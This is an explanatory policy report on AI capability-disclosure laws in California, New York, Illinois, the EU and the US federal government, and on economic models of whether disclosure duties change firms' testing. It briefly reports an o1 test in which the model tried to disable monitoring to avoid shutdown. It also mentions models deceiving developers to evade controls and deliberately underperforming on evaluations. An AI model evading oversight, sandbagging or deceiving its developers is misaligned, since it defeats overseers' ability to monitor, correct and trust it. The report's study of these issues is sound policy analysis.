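# Mandatory disclosure of AI capability and testing results, and what it teaches developers about their own systems

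## What disclosure mandates are meant to teach AI developers

A disclosure mandate for artificial intelligence is a law that requires companies to publish, or file with a government, what they know about the abilities and risks of the AI models they build. California passed one in 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. These laws apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which they usually identify by the amount of computing power used in training. Supporters mostly argue that outsiders need the information, including customers before they buy and legislators before they write further rules. Some also expect the companies to understand their own products better as a result. The way developers make these models helps explain why a company might need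 a law for that.

### Why a developer can be ignorant of its own product

A conventional program follows instructions that someone wrote. Developers make a machine-learning model by choosing a general design, feeding it data and letting an automatic procedure adjust its internal numbers, billions of them in a large model, until the outputs improve. Because nobody writes the rules the model ends up following, developers can't look them up and have to test the trained model to find out what it can do.

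In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt uses Watson, the IBM computer that beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, to illustrate the problem. Under the heading "U.S. Cities", a clue asked for the city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. Both humans answered Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto. IBM's engineers offered several possible explanations: the system gave category titles little weight, some American towns are also called Toronto, and the Canadian Toronto has a baseball team in the American League. They could not tell which was right, and they had no ready way to stop Watson from making the mistake again.

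Tutt distinguishes predictability (how hard it is to foresee what a system will do) from explainability (how hard it is to say why it did it). Drug makers have long faced both difficulties. Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease when it discovered that the drug treated erectile dysfunction, and the hair-growth treatment Rogaine began as a blood-pressure medicine. A company can establish what a drug does long before anyone works out the mechanism, if anyone ever does. Similarly, AI testing shows a developer how a model behaves under certain conditions but mostly doesn't explain why.

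An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers describe their evaluations, results and safeguards in a system card, or model card, published with the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites one result from the card for OpenAI's model o1. Testers led the model to believe that its actions were being monitored and that it would be shut down if it acted on its goal. In 5% of cases, it tried to deactivate the monitoring. Nobody could have found that figure by reading OpenAI's code, and the figure doesn't explain why the behaviour appeared in those cases or what would stop it.

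### Reporting, testing and learning

Laws can attach two different obligations to such tests. A duty to report requires a developer to disclose the results it already has, while a duty to test requires it to run tests, which can produce results that might not otherwise exist. The strictest duty to test is what Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call approval regulation, in which developers must run a minimum set of experiments and obtain a government licence that depends at least partly on them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new drugs this way. In a short 2016 version of his argument, Tutt proposed something close to it for the riskiest algorithms, such as those that drive cars, which would stay off the market until trials had proved them safe and effective.

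If the law only requires developers to report what they find, a developer that would rather not know whether its system has a dangerous ability can choose not to look for it. It then has nothing to disclose and has broken no rule. A duty to test removes that option, at least for the tests the law names.

A developer counts as learning from a mandate when it obtains a fact that it did not have, that it would not have sought anyway, and that reaches the people who decide whether and how to release the model. The first condition rules out writing up old results, and the second rules out tests the firm was going to run in any case. The o1 result fails the second condition because OpenAI published it before California's SB 53 existed, so whatever the company learned from it was not due to that law. The second condition is also the hardest to check, because nobody can observe what a firm would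 have done without the law.

The third condition concerns the firm as a decision-maker. An engineer may have known for months that a model fails in some way. If the people who approve releases hear of it only because a form asked, the firm has learned something, even though the engineer has not. (Whether they then act on it is another matter. The Midas Project, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), reports that when a company's safety commitments collide with shipping a model, the commitments seem to give way.)

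### Where the claim comes from

Tutt mainly wanted to keep dangerous products off the market, and he treated knowledge as a by-product. He did point out that no central body decided how much testing an algorithm needs before release, so the maker decided.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a one- to two-page record of a model's intended uses, the data used to evaluate it and its error rates for different groups of people. The proposal responded to failures that came to light only after release. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face, and she and other researchers went on to show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The paper says that this kind of reporting improves understanding of the model, and it lists developers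 among those who benefit. It supports the claim with reasoning and two sample cards, one for a smile detector and one for a detector of toxic comments, but it does not measure whether filling in a card taught the developers anything.

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, made the fullest version of the argument in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). AI Now emphasizes the knowledge the FDA generates, whereas the usual view emphasizes the bad drugs the agency stops. It cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski, who wrote that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to research them by requiring evidence for market entry. AI Now concludes that regulators should design rules for "information production, rather than just product safety", and suggests that AI systems may likewise be opaque partly because companies lack incentives to study them.

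Kapczynski's account supports a duty to test. The drug companies did the research because they could not sell their products without it, and a rule that only asked for existing files would not have had that effect. AI Now thinks FDA-style methods carry over best to finished applications, where a regulator can ask whether the product works for a stated purpose. It sees a potentially intractable problem with the general-purpose models underneath, which SB 53 and similar measures regulate, because nobody can list the possible harms in advance. AI Now also did not endorse a new agency for AI.

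The California Report has a more political origin. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill stricter than the later SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* traces the expert group behind the report to his veto statement, and a California State Senate press release presents SB 53 as drawing on the group's recommendations.

The report suggests conflicting answers about what developers stand to learn from disclosure. Its historical cases concern firms that hid what they knew. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements stressing uncertainty, and ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Disclosure would have taught the public a great deal but the companies nothing. On AI, however, Bommasani and colleagues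 write that developers alone are "simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology", so transparency can reveal only as much as developers know. Yet they also argue that disclosure would burden companies little, because companies already produce much of the information for internal use. That may well be true, but the more of the information a company already has, the less it learns by publishing it. The report proposes that outside evaluators fill the gap in developers' knowledge.

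By the time SB 53 had been law for a year, its supporters had settled on the word "evidence" to describe what it provides. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) called it a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a longer study also from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says governments face a dilemma because early rules may entrench policies that do not work, while late ones may leave society exposed. It argues that SB 53 eases this dilemma by generating evidence about AI risks "to inform future policies". The law trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives government bodies power to check. This evidence is meant to teach policymakers. The word "generating" is also ambiguous, since disclosure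 can give legislators new evidence without telling the company anything it didn't already know.

### How a mandate could teach

Disclosure mandates can teach developers about their own systems most directly by forcing tests that nobody would otherwise have run. A developer cannot complete a template that requires error rates by sex and skin type without breaking down its results that way. Mitchell and colleagues give a parallel from car safety, where testers began to use crash dummies modelled on women only after research on real accidents had shown that side impacts seriously injured women's heads more often than men's. Testers could have learned this earlier by using such dummies.

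Compiling a report can also bring together knowledge scattered across a firm. One team may know how well a model writes malicious code and another how easily users get around its safeguards, and the two findings may be more worrying together than separately. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML v0 Draft Chapter 2* (2021), a guide to documenting machine-learning systems, notes that internal documentation improves communication between collaborating teams. AI Now adds that records preserve knowledge of how a system came about, which would otherwise be lost when staff leave. An executive who has to sign the report also has a personal reason to ask what is behind it. Because a duty to report can be enough to produce these benefits, they are the best hope that laws that do not prescribe tests will still teach developers about their systems.

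Publication also lets outsiders correct developers' mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues argue that thousands of outsiders are willing to examine models, have different backgrounds from the developers' staff, and have no commercial stake in the answer. *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, proposes that developers of medical algorithms disclose what underlies their products so that hospitals, doctors and insurers can evaluate them alongside the FDA. Outsiders need access as well as documents, though. The California Report describes terms of service that in effect threaten independent safety researchers with bans or legal action, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for protection. Corrections also tend to arrive after a model's release, when developers can apply them only to the next one.

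Finally, comparable results would show a firm how it performs relative to its competitors. A developer that measures a 5% failure rate can better judge that result if it knows that three competitors report 1% on the same test. Mitchell and colleagues expected developers to use model cards for such comparisons when deciding how to train their own systems, and Bommasani and colleagues hope for a "race to the top" once everyone can see which companies lag. Both outcomes depend on companies running the same test in the same way.

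### How it could fail

A mandate could leave developers knowing less about their systems than before. If a firm must publish whatever it finds, and a bad finding can delay a launch or turn up in a lawsuit, it may prefer not to test. This temptation is strongest when firms must report results but don't have to test. If the law requires only a few tests, the temptation remains for everything those tests don't cover.

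Firms might also test only what the form asks for. This may be tolerable for a drug, because regulators know roughly which organs to watch. Carpenter and Ezell list deep uncertainty about harms among the ways the drug model fits frontier AI badly, along with the difficulty of defining the regulated product. A checklist written under such uncertainty will miss things, and staff who have completed it may believe that their testing was thorough. Letting companies choose their own tests avoids an outdated list, but it also lets them write the standards they are graded against, which The Midas Project complains about.

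How much a developer learns from compiling a disclosure report also depends on who writes it. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that well-documented safety practices could protect a developer in court. That gives developers a good reason to document their practices, but also a reason to have lawyers draft the report, and lawyers will prefer wording that commits the company to nothing. If an engineer remarks that a test seemed too easy, decision-makers should read that remark, but a cautious lawyer would delete it. Once the published report leaves out candid internal discussion, compiling it no longer gathers much knowledge.

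The last worry is that disclosure takes time from people who would otherwise be inventing better tests, since they are often the ones qualified to fill in the forms. AI Now concedes that documentation requirements may make development more expensive and discourage open experimentation. Partnership on AI sees an opposite effect, because an external requirement gives a team an argument for more staff and money. Which effect is larger probably depends on the firm, and a company with a large compliance department can handle a good deal of paperwork before it affects the researchers.

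### The case against a mandate

Opponents have focused their criticism on the idea of an FDA for AI. In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argue that the United States has never had a regulator for general-purpose technologies such as software or computers and does not need one now. They write that the agencies for cars and medicine already know how AI affects those fields, and that a dedicated AI agency would tend to serve the large companies it oversees.

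They also criticize transparency rules, arguing that developers cannot accurately disclose what they cannot explain. They quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says that even the people who train deep networks generally cannot account for the networks' decisions. This is a good objection to a law that requires explanations, but a much weaker one to a law that requires test results, because OpenAI could report its 5% without knowing the cause. Their stronger objection is that companies update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many audits would be out of date before anyone finished them.

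The argument returned in 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering releasing advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", like a drug. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026) responds by pointing to the harm done by delay. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol three years after Europe had it, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to reach registration, whereas an AI model may be released and replaced within 10 to 15 months.

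These critics accept that developers learn from testing, but they object to making it compulsory. The same 2026 essay favours voluntary testing and information-sharing, and the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) praises CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, for "collaboration, technical evaluation, and intra-industry learning". A mandate adds paperwork without teaching developers anything more if they would run the same tests and share the results anyway. But if they would skip tests that threaten a launch, voluntary arrangements will miss the facts that developers have most reason to avoid.

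## What the laws and proposals require developers to test, record and publish

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to write down how they look for catastrophic dangers, follow what they have written and publish summaries of the results. They do not name any tests that developers must run, so whether the laws create a duty to test depends mostly on what each company puts in its own document. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations regardless of what a company has promised. The US federal government once demanded test results but now mostly seeks early access to the models.

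### One template in three states

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, is aimed at few companies. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

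Almost all of SB 53's testing requirements apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model, but they learn nothing about the model from writing the report, which only has to include a website address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use.

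The law also covers a narrow range of harms. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A developer can fully comply without knowing how often its model gives bad medical advice, or whether it makes more errors for some groups of people than for others, which the original model cards were meant to record.

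New York and Illinois adopted these definitions almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, then signed the overhauled version on March 27, 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois passed its law in July 2026, becoming the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common state-level model emerging (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

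### A duty to keep one's own promises

The central document in all three laws is the safety framework, a large developer's published policy on catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists ten subjects the framework must address, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses whether a model has reached them, how it applies safeguards in response, how it uses third parties, and how it reviews the assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer must also "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework.

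The requirement to "comply with" a published framework can turn a voluntary promise to test into a legal duty. If a company promises in its framework to test every new model for help with biological weapons, releasing an untested one breaks the law. But the company chooses what to promise, because SB 53 sets no minimum number of tests and no standard of quality. A developer can even drop a test by rewriting its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A framework that described no testing at all would probably fail, since the developer must explain how it assesses capabilities. New York also leaves the details to the developer, but its wording is slightly more demanding. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's must describe how it "approaches" them.

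AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws, argues that lawmakers are right to begin by requiring transparency, because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. If a legislature had listed specific tests in 2025, some of them would probably have been too easy for the models of 2026.

The same design limits how much developers can learn. *Introducing SB53.info*, a guide to the bill, says most frontier developers would not have to do anything qualitatively new, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had already written policies that met many of the requirements, and xAI had a draft. In the act's findings, California's legislators also describe such frameworks as an established industry practice, and object only that some developers' reporting is inconsistent or insufficient. A company therefore learns more under SB 53 only if it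 would otherwise have broken its own policy, perhaps because a competitor was about to release something. Outsiders can't easily tell how often that happens.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. A complaint has already accused OpenAI of breaching the law. Only California's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and so does Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A fine of that size is unlikely to persuade a company to run a test that threatens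 to delay a major release by several weeks, though bad publicity might.

### What a transparency report has to contain

A large developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can include these summaries in the system card it would have published anyway. The developer also explains in its framework when it considers a model modified enough to need a new report.

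The word "summaries" lets developers leave out details of how they tested. Suppose one developer gives its model four attempts at a hacking task, and another gives its model 400 attempts and better tools. Both can report that the model stayed below the threshold without publishing the number of attempts. An outside expert who might have told the first developer that four attempts were too few would not know that it had made only four.

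The report is due before or at release, so the law does not guarantee outsiders time to correct a mistake before the public starts using the model. The developer is more likely to have that time, because its framework has to explain how it reviews its assessments as part of the decision to release.

Under SB 53, developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the redacted information for five years. The law sets up no routine check on whether the redactions were necessary.

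It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. This exception could weaken the incentive to test, because a company that never looked for a problem can sincerely say it knows of none, while one that tested and found a problem cannot. A court might still find such a statement unreasonable if the company had the money and staff to check.

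#### Models used inside the company

SB 53 also covers internal use, because developers often use a new model themselves before selling it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that use. New York has the same rule, except that a developer needs the regulator's agreement to use a different schedule.

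The words "any assessment" create a duty to report, so a developer that has made no assessment since its last filing has nothing to summarise, unless it committed to making one in its framework. The public will not see the filings, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" and much narrower than the vetoed SB 1047.

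#### Provisions that help bad news travel

Some less prominent parts of SB 53 may teach developers more about their own systems than the transparency report does. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. One type of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but this counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers therefore don't have to report deception as an incident when they find it by deliberately testing for it, which removes one reason not to test.

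The act also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the act, and must send monthly updates to whoever files a report. At least once a quarter, developers must share these reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. This gives engineers a legal way to raise concerns with the people who approve releases, although a test result that is merely puzzling would not qualify. New York left whistleblower protections out of its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

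### What New York dropped

New York once considered a much stronger rule on testing. An earlier print of the New York State Senate bill, S.6953-A, would have required a developer to have a written safety protocol in place before releasing a frontier model. The developer could design its own testing procedure, but the protocol had to describe it in detail. It also had to explain how the tests assessed whether the risk of critical harm could rise if someone misused the model, modified it, ran it with more computing power, combined it with other software or used it to create another frontier model, or if the model evaded control.

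The developer also had to record the specific tests and results behind any assessment in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, dropped this duty when it replaced the earlier article with one modelled on California's law. Developers must still keep for five years anything they redact from a published document, but this does not cover test logs that were never part of such a document.

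Developers would probably have learned more from this duty than from anything else New York gave up. When a new model scores higher than its predecessor, the cause may be the model or a change in the test, and staff can tell the two apart only if they can rerun the old test. Good laboratories already keep the records needed to do this, but a legal duty would have ensured that they did so even in a hurried month before a launch, and that the records were kept after the people who made them had left.

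The final act also dropped the earlier print's ban on releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, its requirement for yearly independent audits, and its fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. New York created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so regulators may be able to ask for more without a new statute. The act's examples of such requirements are information gathered after an incident, plans for sharing information and the transmission of frameworks. It is unclear whether the office's power extends to detailed test records.

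### The auditors in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to pay a third party to audit every year whether it has complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports. The act takes effect at the start of 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028. Latham & Watkins find no equivalent audit requirement in California or New York.

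The auditor can see unredacted documents and any other material it reasonably needs, but the company may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. In its report, the auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

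An auditor under this law examines the company rather than the model. If the company promised in its framework to test a model's hacking ability, the auditor may discover that staff skipped the test, and an executive may first learn of this from the audit. But the auditor does not have to run the missing test, and the act doesn't require an assessment of whether the company promised enough.

Critics objected to the audit clause while the bill was still in the legislature. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes the Republican leader in the state senate, John Curran, who saw nothing to stop "my next-door neighbor" from serving as an auditor. The final text mostly addresses this. Auditors need demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot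 depend on the result. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology industry group, made a better objection, that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". If a company's framework promises "appropriate" testing, the auditor has to decide what was appropriate, and a company that wants an easy audit has a reason to write its framework vaguely.

A bill before the New York State Senate (2026), introduced by Senator Gounardes in May 2026, would add yearly verification to the RAISE Act. The verifier would report where a framework needs more clarity and detail, whether the developer's redactions were lawful, and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk are inconsistent with the verifier's findings. From 2029, only state-accredited verifiers could do the work.

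Illinois also requires developers to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format, to make their claims easier to verify. The format would help a developer compare itself with its competitors if the summaries contained comparable numbers, but the act does not require any.

### Europe's duty to evaluate

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The developer must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. A company cannot escape these duties by editing its own policy.

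Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date, including the testing process and results. They must give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request, but the public has no right to see it. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this requirement. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain. For a model with systemic risk, this includes a detailed description of the evaluation strategy and its results, the criteria and metrics, and the method for identifying the model's limitations.

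The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets most of the standards for a good evaluation. Companies can sign it to show that they comply, and those that do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. Signatories must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Their evaluations must be valid and reproducible. The code also sets rules for elicitation, which is the effort to bring out the best a model can do, and requires testers to reduce the chance that a model deliberately underperforms. Independent evaluators must take part unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one.

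The code also calls for open-ended testing to reveal unexpected behaviour and the limits of what a model can do. No other rule now in force comes as close to requiring developers to look for behaviour and capabilities that nobody has thought to list. Developers still decide how thoroughly to look, and the technical standards a regulator would need to judge their effort are far from complete.

Signatories put the results in a Model Report, which normally has to reach the AI Office by the time the model goes on the European market. The report explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable and includes samples of the model's inputs and outputs so that officials can judge the tests themselves. The company has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The code therefore requires more evidence than California's law but makes less of it public.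 This may help developers understand their own systems, because staff can write more frankly to a regulator than to the public, though they will still be aware that this regulator can fine the company.

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these obligations. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, which could be enough to affect whether it delays a release.

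There is little public evidence yet on compliance with the testing rules. Early signs from another part of Article 53, which requires a public summary of training data, are not encouraging. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that even the published summaries were very hard to find, and that the researchers came across those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral more or less by accident. If companies take this little care with a public document, the AI Office will probably need to read the confidential ones closely.

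### The federal government, from reports to access

The first American mandate of this kind was President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to require companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, security measures and adversarial test results. The government's standards institute was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any relevant testing they had conducted, and a company that had conducted none could meet this requirement by saying so. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

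Voluntary arrangements took its place. In May 2026 CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, reached testing agreements with developers. Government testers may well find something that a company's staff missed, particularly where the work needs classified knowledge, but these agreements bind only the companies that choose to make them.

An executive order of June 2026 went further, calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. It explicitly imposed no licensing requirement, but events that month made that assurance look weaker. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) describes how Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos from the public because of its cybersecurity risks, shared it with selected organisations, and then released Fable 5, a version with guardrails. Three days later the US Commerce Department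 used export controls to order both models offline worldwide, citing a claimed jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). The models returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), argues that this amounts to licensing in practice, though nobody has published the conditions. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose how the framework operates. Outsiders cannot tell which tests the government runs or how much it tells developers afterwards. Developers have learned that they can lose the whole market for a model within days because of a weakness in its safeguards. That could make them test harder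 before release, or make them more careful about what they write down.

### Proposals that would require more

Several proposals would take the choice of tests away from developers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and require companies to take part before deploying an advanced AI system. The department would run standardised and classified tests and could demand a model's code, training data and weights. A company that deployed without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Under this bill a developer could not avoid a finding by choosing not to test for it, but the government's testers, rather than the developer, would gain the experience of testing.

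Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a broader scheme in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It combines mandatory risk assessments and outside testing with evaluators working inside the laboratories, and it would let the government block risky training. Amodei also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Even without new tests, this wait would help developers learn by giving them time to act on earlier results.

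A Massachusetts Senate clause on independent testing would give the work to people with less reason than developers to hope for a good result. An October 2026 proposal would have developers disclose how they use AI to build new models. Companies would learn something from this only if the proposal called for measurements they don't already make.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose that developers report safety-critical findings to government, other developers and independent experts, with different recipients getting different levels of detail. They expect this to help developers make better decisions about risk. Most of that benefit would come from reading other companies' reports, which developers cannot do under California's law because the filings are confidential. From 2027, the state will publish only anonymised and aggregated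 information about critical incidents.

### What regulation has cost in delayed releases

Opponents of mandates often warn that companies will withhold products from places with strict rules. The best evidence on this is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and uses public sources to work out why some arrived late or not at all. Compared with the United States, 11% of releases were late or missing in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

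Most of the delays did not involve the best models. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest at the time on a capability index. The EU waited once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, though software developers in Europe could use the model from the first day.

GovAI's researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation, mostly data protection law and especially its rules on training with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026), a report on the study for the news service MLex, draws the same distinction. However, the act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the eight-year period, and the AI Office could not yet enforce them.

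The study therefore shows that regulation can keep models out of a market, but it provides very little evidence about duties to test, because being legally barred from using certain data is a different problem from needing another three weeks for evaluations. It also counts only late releases, so it would miss the cost of a test that a company paid for and finished on time. For the first five months of 2026, the study found no publicly released model that reached the EU or UK late, and it suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater obstacle for Europeans. Repeating the study for the year after August 2026 would provide much more information about the AI Act.

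### The regimes compared

The table puts the same questions to each regime whose terms are definite enough to compare.

| Regime | Must the developer run tests? | Who chooses the tests? | When is the report due? | Who sees it? | What may the developer withhold? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only those its own framework promises | The developer | At or before release; internal-use summaries normally every three months | The public; a state office for internal use | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details, with reasons | Up to $1 million per violation |
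| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from 2027) | As in California | The developer | As in California | The public; the financial services department for internal use | As in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | As in California, with a yearly audit of compliance | The developer | As in California; audit published within 30 days | The public; state officials; the auditor, unredacted | As in California, but not from the auditor | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
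| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, for models with systemic risk | The developer, within the code's rules on risks and quality | Normally by market release, for signatories | The AI Office; the public sees a summary at most | Sensitive details in the public summary | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, rescinded 2025) | No; it had to report the tests it ran | The developer, until federal guidance arrived | Continuously, without a link to release | The federal government | No public version | None set out in the order |
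| June 2026 executive order | No; access is voluntary | The government | Access up to 30 days before release | The federal government | No public version | None for declining, though the government has separately used export controls |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (proposed) | It must submit to government tests | The Department of Energy | Before deployment | The Department of Energy | Nothing the programme needs | At least $1 million a day |

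## Economic models of whether a duty to disclose makes firms test more or less

California, New York and Illinois let developers choose most of their own tests but require them to report the results. Economists have studied since the 1980s how a duty to report changes a firm's willingness to test. Their models mostly predict that firms will test less, because a firm that must publish bad results can avoid producing them by not testing. The prediction assumes that firms test only to persuade buyers or regulators, but AI developers often have other reasons to test.

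### When silence gives a firm away

One of the earliest results in this literature suggests that disclosure laws are unnecessary. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may not lie, but doesn't have to label the boxes. A buyer who sees no label should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Since buyers always assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best by disclosing the exact number.

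The economist Paul Milgrom published a similar argument in the same year. In this process, which economists call unravelling, the firm with the best product discloses first, the next best discloses to avoid being lumped with the rest, and so on until only the worst has a reason to stay silent. If AI markets worked like this, California could rely on its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk without also requiring transparency reports.

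But unravelling happens only if buyers know that the seller has the information. An AI developer that publishes no result for a test may have disliked the result or never run the test. Buyers who can't tell which will think somewhat worse of a silent firm, but not as badly as if they knew it was hiding a result. A firm with a bad result can therefore stay silent and pass for one that never tested.

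### Why compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, describe the paradox that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". They assume that testing is free. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested and got a bad result, since it had no reason not to test, and unravelling starts again. When disclosure is mandatory and sellers obey the law, buyers know that a silent seller has not tested. They then treat its product as average, so a seller who is content with that can safely choose not to test.

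*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) presents a model in which testing costs money, and costs some firms more than others. Each firm sells a different product, and neither the firm nor its customers know how much harm the product does until the firm tests it. Buyers cannot see whether a firm has tested, but the state can find out through subpoenas and compelled testimony.

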